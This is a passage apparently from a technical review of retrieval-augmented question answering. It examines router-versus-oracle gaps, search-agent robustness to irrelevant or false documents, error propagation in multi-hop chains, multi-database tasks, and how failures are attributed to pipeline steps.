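All three studies are consistent with the view that the question alone doesn't give a router enough information. Methods that used a search result or an answer gained far more than methods that did not. But luck could also help explain why routers fall so far short of the oracle. An oracle that picks the best outcome for each question gets credit for lucky successes, which inflates its score, so some of the gap may be impossible for any router to close.

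Luck cannot explain the gains from searching before routing, because a router that reads passages cannot tell which of them will lead the reader to a lucky guess. Its success therefore reflects real differences between the passages. In each study, however, there are reasons to think the remaining gap is inflated.

In the Danish study, the cascade answers every query for which any of its three methods returns documents. Nearly all of the remaining 0.32-point gap between the cascade and the oracle must therefore come from the choice among answers that were all based on retrieved documents. Hussain and Nielbo generated each answer once, with the model's default settings, so random differences in wording and content may account for part of the gap. The near-even split between the combined search and HyDE on the 722 queries is consistent with that, but real differences between the methods could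 also produce it.

The oracle used by Six and colleagues is especially likely to benefit from luck, because their filter keeps only questions on which one method beat all four others. Suppose that each of five methods had an independent 20 percent chance of leading to a correct answer. Exactly one would succeed on 41 percent of questions, and these would pass the filter. The oracle would get all of them right, while any router would get 20 percent. In the actual test, the router matched the oracle's choice on 32.2 percent of the questions, so the winning method was somewhat predictable, but this does not show how much more a better router could predict.

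Grading errors, like luck, inflate the oracle's lead. Fang and colleagues examined 120 questions on which the judge marked only the text memory's reply correct. For 73 of them, the user's history contained an answer, and in most of these cases the text memory's reply included less than half of the reference answer. If the judge had marked those replies wrong, the oracle's 9.4-point lead would have shrunk by at least 2.5 points.

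*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only direct test of the luck explanation, but it studies routing between language models, not between sources or search methods. It compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best router on each benchmark trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points. The five best methods never differed by more than about half a point, although the routers differed widely in design and often picked different models for the same question. One of the best methods looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

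Lu and colleagues then tested whether the routers just needed better training. They increased the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371 on their own benchmark, which has nine models to choose from, and used a larger encoder fine-tuned for routing. These changes improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. The routers still tended to choose the models that are strongest overall. About 65 percent of the gap came from the 14 percent of questions that only one, two or three of the nine models had answered correctly.

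Luck would also produce that pattern, since an isolated correct answer is more likely to be a fluke. So they collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test questions and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, and it kept 93 percent of its lead over the best router.

This is good evidence that the gap does not come mainly from single lucky answers, but a majority vote cannot remove all the bias. Suppose nine models each had a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly. Each would get a majority of ten attempts right, meaning at least six, about 63 percent of the time. At least one of the nine would almost always do so, and the oracle would score nearly 100 percent, although no router could average more than 60 percent. How many real questions are like this depends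 on how often the models' answers vary between attempts, which cannot be determined from the oracle's accuracy.

Choosing each model on five of its answers and scoring it on the other five would remove this bias. The same test would work for search methods and memories, where each oracle described here uses only one answer per option. It could show how much of the cascade's remaining 0.32 points a better choice of method could gain.

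## When does an early mistake leave the answer unharmed, and when does it do extra damage?

Routers will keep making mistakes, because a question often doesn't reveal where its answer is. The damage from a routing or retrieval mistake depends on how often the reader still answers correctly afterwards (w after a misroute and m after a retrieval miss, in the earlier formula). Mistakes do extra damage when they leave the reader getting fewer questions right than it would with no documents.

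### When another passage will do

Many collections repeat the same facts, so a search can miss one passage and return another that works just as well. This probably explains many of the near-ties between search methods, and it may be why leaving the transcripts out of Gaikwad's memory stores did so little harm.

Large dense indexes usually use approximate search, which is fast but misses some of the passages closest to the query. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, deliberately lowered recall by replacing up to 60 percent of the closest passages with slightly more distant ones, then had a language model answer from the resulting passages. On HotpotQA, a judge model's average grade stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10 at every level of recall. Grades on sets of web queries and biomedical questions varied just as little.

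However, "recall" here means overlap with the results of an exact search, not the share of gold evidence found. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) also found that approximate search caused only a slight loss and barely changed the share of gold documents found. These experiments therefore show that an approximate index is usually safe, but not that a reader can do without the evidence. The judge's grading in the 2026 study may also have been too lenient to detect a modest decline, since the grades were already close to the maximum.

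### What the model already knows

A model can answer correctly from its own knowledge even when the search fails completely, which hides the failure. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested 12 search agents, systems in which a model decides what to search for next and when to answer. They replaced the search tool with a simulator that wrote one document for each query, and controlled whether that document was relevant, true and from a credible-looking source.

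In one condition tested by Rousseau and colleagues, every document was on topic but false. GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system got at least 10 percent right. On BrowseComp-Plus, the many-clue puzzles that Bilal and colleagues also used, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models showed the same pattern when they had no search tool. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating search agents on HotpotQA should also measure closed-book accuracy.

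*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examines 366 questions that models cannot answer from memory and for which some agents found gold evidence and others did not. Agents that found the evidence answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that did not. Question difficulty cannot explain this gap, because both groups faced the same questions. The agents that found the evidence may also have been better readers, but that could account for only a small part of such a large gap.

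### Searching too much and searching too little

Searching an unnecessary source usually does less harm than a misroute, because the needed evidence is still there. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) counted both kinds of mistake in an assistant that remembers long conversations.

The assistant stores short summaries along with the full logs. Summaries are quick to read but can omit a detail needed to answer a later question. For example, "severe peanut allergy" might become "dietary preferences", which doesn't help when the user asks whether a snack is safe. A small trained router reads the retrieved summaries and decides whether they are sufficient or the system should consult the logs.

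On the 1,540 questions of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the assistant was right 75.5 percent of the time with summaries alone, 87.3 percent when it always read the logs, and 85.1 percent when the router chose between them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers. The router wrongly chose the summaries in 61 cases and chose the logs needlessly in 371. The 61 mistakes directly reduced accuracy because the summaries lacked something the answer needed, such as a name or an exact value. The 371 mostly increased token use, since a question sent to the logs used about 8,900 input tokens, compared with about 850 for one answered from summaries.

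Needless escalation did sometimes turn a correct answer wrong, though. Zhu and colleagues also compared the answers with and without the logs for each of the 601 questions that the router escalated. The summaries alone would have answered 339 of these correctly, so escalating them was unnecessary, and reading the logs made 26 of those answers wrong, or about one in 13. The logs also corrected 170 answers that the summaries would have got wrong.

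The exact ratio of 61 to 371 is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports 96 and 148 wrongly trusted summaries in two analyses of questions that the summaries alone had failed to answer correctly. These larger counts may include questions that the logs could not have answered either. Even with 148, needless escalations would be two and a half times as common as wrongly trusted summaries. The judge was also told to grade generously, so it may have accepted some vague answers that a user would have found useless.

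*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, November 2026) compares two routers in a system for questions such as who ran a company in a given year. The router decides whether to search and whether the question concerns the present, the past or neither. One version skips the search only for a hand-written list of trivia, while the other is trained and has no such list. Their answers were equally correct on all 770 questions.

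That test could hardly have shown a difference between the two routers. Removing the router and always searching also gave the same scores. On 693 of the questions, searching was always the right choice, and both routers always searched. Among the other 77, the rule router skipped the search on ten and the trained router on seven, all of them trivia such as arithmetic, for which the system has fixed replies. The routers also agreed almost completely about which questions concerned the past. Agarwal and colleagues had revised the trained router after seeing earlier versions fail on the test questions, so they describe the tie as an optimistic estimate.

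One of those earlier versions skipped the search for 26 of the 77 questions, which lost 16 correct answers and gained none. Exact match fell from 94.8 to 74.0 percent. The reader in this system can only copy text from passages, so every wrong skip lost the answer. A language model would probably have answered some of the 16 correctly without a search.

### Can repeated searches make up for a weak search engine?

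An agent can try another query when the first one fails. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by giving the same agents two different search engines over a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. One was BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and the other was a dense search with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents. The table shows the results for 830 questions. "Evidence found" is the share of needed documents returned across all of an agent's searches.

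| Agent | Accuracy, keyword | Accuracy, dense | Evidence found, keyword | Evidence found, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 47.3% |

The relative gap between the keyword and dense search engines was much larger before agents ran their own searches. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, the top five keyword results contained 1.2 percent of the needed documents and the top five dense results 14.5 percent, about 12 times as many. GPT-5, which ran more than 20 searches per question, found 61.7 percent with the keyword engine and 79.0 percent with the dense engine, about 1.3 times as many. Its accuracy was a fifth lower with keyword search than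 with dense search. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which searched about ten times per question, was more than half lower.

These agents recovered by finding the evidence later rather than by answering correctly without it. In all five rows, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.0 points for every point of evidence lost. All five models are well behind the current generation.

The search engine still matters with newer models. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* that BM25's usual settings suit short passages, while the documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5.4 scored 64 percent with the usual settings and 82 percent with tuned ones. They tuned the settings on 100 questions from this benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

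With tuned BM25 and tools to browse up to 1,000 results per search and open the documents it chose, GPT-5 reached 74.6 percent. Under the same judge, it had scored 58.3 percent in the original keyword set-up and 73.0 percent with dense search. Much of the apparent weakness of keyword search therefore came from how the original test had set it up. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, reached 83.1 percent. The better engine also depends on the collection. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat dense searches.

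Finding more evidence helps only if the agent looks at it. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of needed documents that appeared anywhere in GPT-5.4's results rose from 70.5 to 95.8 percent, but the share whose excerpts it viewed never exceeded 74.7 percent. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a similar result for two other models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. Returning 20 results instead of 5 raised recall of the gold documents by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 (95 percent confidence interval −5 to 6), and the agents did not open gold pages any more often. A change in recall had a large effect in the first experiment because every result went straight into the prompt.

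Repeated searching also uses many more tokens. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that could search BM25 repeatedly scored 69.4 on the full collection of 511,959 documents, against 54.8 for a single search, but it made about six calls per question and used 101,000 tokens instead of 5,800. Another agent explored the same documents with file-system tools that cannot rank the whole collection. It scored about 37, well below the single search, so repeated attempts did not make up for a tool that rarely found the right documents.

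A long search can be a sign that an agent will not answer correctly. On questions where the agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior* disagreed, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that did not. The unsuccessful agents probably kept searching because they had not found the evidence, rather than failing because they searched more.

### Is partial evidence worse than none?

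If a system finds only one fact in a chain of three, the model may fill in the rest from memory and present the answer with unjustified confidence. *Anchored Confabulation* (April 2026) tested this on 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question from retrieved passages, with zero, one, two or all three of the correct intermediate facts added to the prompt.

The paper measures the effect from the wording of the answers, counting an answer as more confident if it has fewer hedging phrases and more specific names. Each question is labeled in advance by whether graph retrieval had done better on it than plain retrieval. The score is the chance that a random question where graph retrieval had done better gets a more confident answer than a random question where it had not. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to the label, and a higher score means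 that answers tend to be worded more confidently on the questions where plain retrieval was the worse choice.

| Correct facts added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.613 |
| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
| All three | 0.536 |

*Anchored Confabulation* interprets the rise in the score after one fact is added as an increase in confident wrong answers. But the score does not count wrong answers, and accuracy could have improved while the score rose. The labels also stay the same when the added facts correct a wrong answer. With all three facts, most answers should be correct, so a score near 0.5 may only mean that the labels no longer identify wrong answers.

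The rise is small. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of at least 0.04, about the same as the difference between 0.613 and 0.656. The paper's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores. The pattern also varied by model. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts, and Llama-3.1-8B's did not rise with one fact. In a control without retrieved passages, Sonnet's score with one fact was 0.534, which is not clearly different from 0.5.

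The experiment therefore gives some reason to distrust a confident tone when evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't show that one fact is worse than none. The HotpotQA results described earlier suggest the opposite, since Gemma3 12B did much better with one of the two gold paragraphs than with neither, although the questions differed.

Even misleading information sometimes does little damage. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave agents a correct hint, a wrong hint or no hint, on 100 questions each. With a wrong hint, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 29 to 26 percent and Nemotron's rose from 13 to 19 percent, but both changes could be due to chance. The agents did follow some of the wrong hints. Nemotron gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 21 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it had no hint. But it would have got most of those questions wrong anyway, and replacing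 one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy.

### Distractors and false documents

In *DeepStress*, the agents coped better with irrelevant documents than with false ones on the right topic. DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research agent, gave a wrong answer 33.8 percent of the time when every document was irrelevant and 59.1 percent of the time when every document was relevant but false. SpiqaDR, a smaller agent, declined to answer 38.0 percent of the time with irrelevant documents but only 15.2 percent of the time with false ones.

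Agents also differed in how they failed. Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5 to 79.2 percent when it received only irrelevant documents. The GPT-5 models mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 calls. Both kinds of failure lower accuracy, but a user can recognise a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

Agents that searched more when the results were poor kept more of their accuracy. Rousseau and colleagues degraded the relevance, truth or apparent credibility of half the documents, one quality at a time, and averaged the results across the three. GPT-5-mini at medium effort fell from 81 to 76 percent correct, while its computation rose by more than half. AutoRefine, a 3-billion-parameter agent whose computation did not change, fell from 67 to 47 percent. The models differ in many other ways, so extra searching may explain only part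 of the difference. The averages also understate the harm from bad content, because they include documents that came from dubious-looking sources but could still be true.

Retrieving more passages raises the risk of including a misleading one. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tests fact-checking on a collection that contains misleading documents. A system that retrieved one document got a misleading one for 21.3 percent of claims. With five documents, at least one was misleading for 44.8 percent, and overall accuracy was lower. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* found that adding irrelevant documents to the gold ones also made answers less accurate. So a router that searches too widely is safer only when the extra sources are unlikely to contradict the right one.

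### A test for builders

A developer can find out whether failed searches are harmless or harmful by comparing accuracy after a miss with closed-book accuracy on the same questions. This requires a set of questions with annotated evidence:

1. Select the questions for which the search missed some of the needed evidence, and count the correct answers.
2. Run the same model on those questions without any passages, with the same rule about when to decline.
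3. Count how many answers were correct only with the passages and how many only without them.

Using closed-book accuracy on the whole set instead could make harmless passages look harmful, since questions with failed searches are often harder than average.

In the invented shop, the search missed evidence for 680 questions, and the assistant still answered 136 of them correctly. If the model answered only 68 of the same questions correctly without the retrieved passages, the incomplete results would be useful, perhaps because other pages repeat part of the policy. If the two counts were about equal, the correct answers would probably come mostly from the model's own knowledge or from guessing. If the model answered 204 correctly without the passages, they would be reducing accuracy overall, and the system should discard them whenever it could detect a miss. The same comparison on misrouted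 questions shows whether the wrong source is worse than no source.

When the facts are private, accuracy alone may not show the harm done by misleading passages, because the model's accuracy without passages may already be close to zero. The developer should therefore also count wrong answers and refusals separately. If the model declines to answer without the passages but answers "30 days" with them, accuracy is zero in both cases, but only the wrong answer causes a customer to miss the 14-day deadline.

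## How does one wrong step spread through a chain of dependent searches?

In a chain of searches, a wrong document can mislead later searches as well as the final answer, because the answer to one hop becomes part of the next query. For example, suppose a system is answering the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, and the first search gives Dublin instead of Belfast. The system then looks up which country Dublin is in, looks up Ireland's currency, and answers "the euro". Both later searches find accurate pages, but the answer is wrong because those pages are about the wrong place.

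A wrong step is hard to detect by checking each step on its own. *THOR* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong choice at the first hop leads the system to look up Peter Jackson's education. A checker that tests only whether the passage supports the answer may approve that step, because the passage does describe his education.

### From Rio Linda to New Jersey

Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026) built HyperProve, a system that relies heavily on its intermediate answers, and published one of its failures. The system first breaks every passage in the collection into single facts and links facts that mention the same people, places or things. It then splits a question into up to four sub-questions and answers them in order.

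The system writes each answer into the next sub-question, for example replacing "that person" with a name. It also starts the next search from up to ten facts connected to that answer and up to ten from a new dense search.

In the published failure, a four-hop question from MuSiQue, the chain went wrong at the second hop:

| Hop | Correct answer | HyperProve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | California | California |
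| 2 | Samuel Brannan | Francis J. Banfield |
| 3 | Sacramento | New York City |
| 4 | Rio Linda | New Jersey |

Banfield was plausible, but the evidence did not support him as the answer. The third query included his name, which also determined many of the query's starting facts and directed the search towards New York City. The fourth search found evidence that fitted New York City, and the system answered "New Jersey".

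Passing answers along still does more good than harm. With gpt-oss-20b, a small and older open-weight model, HyperProve answered 71.6 percent of 1,000 MuSiQue questions correctly, and 64.5 percent when it was stopped from carrying the intermediate answers' entities forward. Removing the fresh search lowered accuracy more, especially in long chains, with drops of about 7 points on two-hop questions and 15 points on four-hop ones. Nguyen Phu and colleagues attribute this to searches being confined to facts linked to the previous answer, as happened in the New Jersey case.

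HyperProve can detect some failures. It marks a step as unanswered if it finds no answer to the sub-question in the evidence, and later gives the reader the best passages from all hops. It did this for 44 of the 166 four-hop questions. It answered about 84 of the 166 wrongly, so at least about 40 wrong answers came from chains in which it had accepted an answer at every step.

Agents that plan their own searches also tend to carry on after a mistake. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system without step-level correction pursued NBC instead of CBS and repeated the same useless search four times. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that search agents made a further 16.7 tool calls on average after the decisive error, and that 45 percent of all tool calls in the failed runs came after it.

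In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require web research or calculation. The original mistake typically came 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs. Because the study examined only failed runs, these figures do not show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed.

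### Where do tasks over many databases fail?

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, October 2026) measures how losses build up when a system has to find several databases, work out how they fit together, and query each one. Each of its 815 tasks comes with a catalog of 11 to 166 databases, of which one to eight are needed. One task asks for the types of vocals in a song that shares its title with a certain film. The system must get the title, *Badlands*, from the film database and use it to query the music database.

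Luo and colleagues tested routing alone, using seven models and six ways of choosing databases. The best combination was GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes, an agent that explores the catalog for up to 30 turns. It picked exactly the right set of databases for 60.55 percent of tasks. The same model scored 23.7 percent when it chose after one fixed look at the catalog, which fits the earlier finding that routers do better once they have searched. When the system also had to describe correctly how the databases fit together, the best score was 34.66 percent, from Claude Opus 5 with Hermes.

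A separate experiment also ran the queries, using four of the seven models. The table shows how many of the 815 tasks were still correct after each requirement was applied, in one fixed setup, again with Hermes. Some counts include half tasks because Luo and colleagues scored ambiguous requests under two interpretations.

| Model | Right databases | And right structure | And right query results |
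|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 482.5 | 282 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 489.5 | 269.5 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 455 | 253 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 421.5 | 235 | 87 |

Of the tasks with the right databases, 55.1 to 58.4 percent also had the right structure. Of the tasks with both, 32.3 to 37.0 percent produced the right results. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right databases for 68 more tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but each completed 87 tasks. These models are slightly older than the newest ones.

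The percentages along one row can be multiplied. For Claude Opus 5, 59.2 percent of tasks had the right databases, 58.4 percent of those had the right structure, and 33.3 percent of those had the right results, so it completed 11.5 percent of tasks. The headline figures can't be multiplied because 60.55 and 34.66 percent belong to different models, and the execution rates come from the other experiment. The 34.66 percent figure also already requires the right databases, so multiplying it by 60.55 percent counts the same failures twice. Multiplying all three headline figures would give about 7 percent, well below what Claude Opus 5 achieved.

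### How much of the loss comes from dependence between steps?

Most of the drop from databases to structure must have a cause other than models' inability to link sources. Only 22 of the 815 tasks need the result of one query in another, so overlooking a dependency can explain at most 22 of the 200.5 tasks that Claude Opus 5 lost at this stage. The structure score also requires the right label for the type of task, such as "parallel" or "exploratory". Both types can involve several independent queries, so a system that chooses the wrong label might still run the right queries.

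The published results suggest that this happened fairly often. In the setup shown above, every required query gave the right result in about 110 to 140 tasks, depending on the model, but only 85 to 94 of these counted as completed. Most of the rest had a wrong label or an unnecessary database.

The 22 dependent tasks test chains more directly. For 19 or 20 of them, depending on the model, at least some setups found exactly the right databases. In those cases the models ordered the databases correctly at least 87.5 percent of the time but completed the whole task in only 4 to 9 percent of attempts. Supplying the correct order made no difference. These results suggest, though only tentatively with so few tasks, that the failures mainly had causes other than the order, perhaps the individual queries or the structure label.

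Improving individual steps did not help the whole task much either. When the router wrote a specific request for each database, instead of sending the user's full request to all of them, the average share of correct query results rose from between 8 and 12 percent to between 16 and 22 percent. The share of completed tasks rose only from about 7 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, because a task fails if even one of its queries does. (These averages include weaker routers than Hermes.)

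Fixing a mistake at the start helped more. For 105 ambiguous requests, such as one about the number of courses in an unnamed department, a single clarifying question raised the share matched to the right database from 18–20 percent to 58–61 percent.

### Why average recall overstates readiness

Luo and colleagues also tested the catalog search on its own. On parallel tasks, which need several independent databases, the first ten results contained 83.77 percent of the required databases on average, but included all of them for only 60.98 percent of tasks. On the other 39 percent, a system that relied only on those results would lack at least one required database.

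The gap widens quickly as tasks need more databases. The last column below shows how often the search would find all the needed databases if misses were independent and every database were equally easy to find.

| Databases needed | Average share found | All found | All found if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% | – |
| 2–3 | 85.1% | 70.1% | 62–72% |
| 4–5 | 79.8% | 40.8% | 32–41% |
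| 6–8 | 61.5% | 3.9% | 2–5% |

(The row for two or three databases leaves out the ambiguous tasks, whose two listed databases are alternatives.)

The measured values all fall within the ranges expected if misses are independent, so most of the collapse can be explained by each additional database adding another chance to miss something. These figures are not an upper limit for an agent, because it can search again. With the best models, Hermes chose exactly the right set of databases for about 60 percent of tasks, slightly more than the 57 percent for which the first ten results included every listed database.

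### What happens after one failed sub-question?

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) tested chains without any retrieval, so search could not have caused the errors. Its 967 questions each consist of four sub-questions, at least one of them mathematical. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The model has to know that George Bernard Shaw wrote the play and was a citizen of Ireland. It then has to calculate the number of years, which is the number of three-person committees that seven people can form. There are 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

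Gu and colleagues asked each sub-question separately and grouped the full questions by how many sub-questions a model got wrong. Even when models got all four sub-questions right, they answered the full question correctly only about 60 percent of the time when answering directly, so knowing the facts did not ensure that they could combine them. Reasoning step by step raised this accuracy by 21.9 percentage points, but it made no difference when a model got three sub-questions wrong.

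Models often reached the correct final answer even after failing a sub-question. The published averages imply that models answering directly still got very roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions right when they had failed at least one of the four sub-questions. Much of this is probably luck, because each question has four answer options and guessing would get 25 percent right.

A test with real searches found a higher survival rate. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) ran GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, on MuSiQue and used a classifier to flag hops whose passages lacked the needed fact.

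| Flagged hops | Correct answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 556 |
| 1 | 52.9% | 868 |
| 2 | 44.9% | 690 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 255 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 47 |

More than half of the answers were still right when one hop was flagged as missing its fact. A missing fact doesn't always cause a wrong step, because the model may already know it. The classifier was also right only 79 percent of the time, so some flagged hops did have their fact. Each row covers a different set of questions, because only a four-hop question can have four flags.

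Gu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of propagation by comparing the same step under two conditions. Models answering directly got the fourth step wrong 28.3 percent of the time when given the correct earlier answers, and 33.0 percent of the time when they had to use their own. Propagation therefore added 4.7 percentage points, but most fourth-step errors occurred even with correct inputs. The high error rate at the end of the chain is mostly due to the last step being harder, although *Omanic* presents it as errors amplifying. Propagation would probably add more in open-ended questions, where a model cannot recover by picking among four options.

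### Do chains decay faster than independent errors would predict?

If errors were independent, the success rate of a chain would be the product of the success rates of its steps. The table compares this prediction with the measured result in three studies.

| Study | What it measures | Steps | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Needed fact present at the last hop | 2 | 46.9% | 43.7% |
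| | | 3 | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| | | 4 | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Nguyen Phu and colleagues | Correct answers | 3 | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| | | 4 | 60.8% | 49.4% |
| Gu and colleagues, reasoning step by step | Correct answers | 4 | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| Gu and colleagues, answering directly | Correct answers | 4 | 57.6% | 50.0% |

The predictions for Mo and colleagues start from the first hop, where the fact was present 68.5 percent of the time. Those for Nguyen Phu and colleagues start from their 78.0 percent accuracy on two-hop questions. The predictions for Gu and colleagues multiply the accuracies of the four steps for each of 12 models, average the results, and assume that a quarter of the failed chains end in a lucky guess. All these predictions are rough. HyperProve's result at three hops could differ from the prediction by chance, but chance would not usually produce a shortfall as large as the 11 points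 at four hops.

Most of the measured values are close to or somewhat below what independent errors would predict, as were those for text questions in Choi and colleagues' simulated shop. No chain did clearly better than predicted, and the shop's SQL questions did much worse.

Even when errors spread through a chain, its success rate can match a prediction based on independence, because the chain has already failed at its first wrong step and any errors that step causes can't make it fail again. Wan and colleagues showed that the exact success rate depends only on how often each step succeeds after all the earlier ones have succeeded.

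The effect of early errors appears in the later steps. In Mo and colleagues' test, the needed fact was present about 68.5 percent of the time at the first hop but only 18.5 percent of the time at the fourth. If the hops had been independent and equally hard, the rate would have stayed at about 68.5 percent. The fourth-hop rate is close to what we would expect if each search worked as well as the first when all the previous steps had succeeded, and almost never worked otherwise.

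A chain's accuracy falls faster than the product of its per-step accuracies when later steps are harder even with the right inputs, as the fourth step was in *Omanic*, or when a system plans long questions badly, as in the SQL part of the simulated shop. It falls more slowly when shortcuts, memory or guesses lead to the right answer despite a failed step. Counting failures by chain length alone cannot separate these causes. For example, *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports that the share of an agent's wrong answers with at least one required passage missing rises from 62 percent at two hops to 81 percent at four, but needing more passages would be enough to produce that increase.

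Newer models still lose accuracy on longer chains. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories correctly answered every question with two linked look-ups when the evidence was easy to find, and at least 91.7 percent when it was buried in other material. With buried evidence, Anthropic's Fable fell to 68.0 percent at four look-ups and scored 71.4 percent at five. If errors were independent, even a model that scored 91.7 percent at two look-ups would score 84 percent at four, so this decline is also faster than independent errors would produce. However, the look-up counts come from the benchmark's design, and some questions may need fewer.

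Developers can test whether a long chain fails because of early mistakes or difficult later steps by supplying the correct earlier answers and rerunning the rest, as Choi and colleagues did.

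## When the evidence is missing, which step lost it?

Supplying the correct earlier answers means running the pipeline again. Trace attribution takes less computation because it uses only the records of failed runs. Developers assign each wrong answer to the first step that failed, as Moldovan and colleagues did in 2003.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns failures to three causes. If no retrieved passage comes from the gold document, the cause is retrieval. If the search found the evidence but the final prompt lacks it, the cause is packing, the selection of passages for the prompt. If the prompt contained the evidence, the cause is generation. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) instructs a language model to name the "earliest, most fundamental error", so a failed search takes precedence over any later mistake in generating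 the answer.

As the invented shop's router showed, the number of errors traced to a step can exceed the number that an oracle for that step would correct. The table adds the search and the reader:

| Step | Wrong answers traced to it | Wrong answers corrected by perfecting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 255 | 141 |
| Search | 544 | 476 |
| Reader | 102 | 102 |
| Total | 901 | 719 |

The traced errors add up to all 901 wrong answers because each wrong answer is assigned exactly one cause. Repairing one step at a time would correct only 719 of them, since the other 182 need at least two repairs. The gap between the errors traced to a step and those corrected by repairing it alone is largest for the router because it comes first.

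### Do two diagnoses of the same answer agree?

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) studied errors in a pipeline that splits documents into passages, searches them, reranks the results and has Llama 3 8B write the answer. They labelled 377 wrong answers by hand, assigning each to the earliest step with a fault. They also wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It assigns the error to the answer-writing step if more than half of the needed passages reached that step. Otherwise, it checks the earlier steps.

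| Step | Errors assigned by people | Errors assigned by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the documents | 77 | 83 |
| Search | 161 | 127 |
| Reranking | 46 | 45 |
| Reader | 93 | 122 |

The totals look fairly similar, but the people and the program agreed on only 57.8 percent of the individual answers. For 40 answers, the people assigned the error to the search and the program assigned it to the reader. The "more than half" rule can cause this disagreement. If a question needs three passages and the search finds two, a person sees that one is missing, while the program assigns the error to the reader because the search found more than half.

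Neither set of labels is certain to be right. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created failures with a known cause. They took runs in which an agent had answered a MuSiQue question correctly, damaged the results of one search, for example by replacing them with off-topic documents, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then gave a wrong answer, they tested whether various methods could identify the damaged search.

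One method measures how much of the correct final answer appears in each hop's results and picks the first hop with too little of it as the faulty one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, it identified 91 percent of the faults at the first hop and none at the second or third. It picked the first hop for 96 percent of all failures, because the first search in a chain rarely returns the final answer, even when it works. For the question about Billy Giles, a perfect first search finds that he died in Belfast, but the page need not mention the final answer, the pound sterling.

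Two other methods did better at the later hops. One was a language-model judge that read the trace, and the other repaired one hop at a time to see whether the answer became correct. But they identified the failed hop only 25 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for picking one of the three hops at random. The samples were small, with 36 failures at the second hop and 21 at the third. Both methods also had access to the correct answer, which a deployed system lacks.

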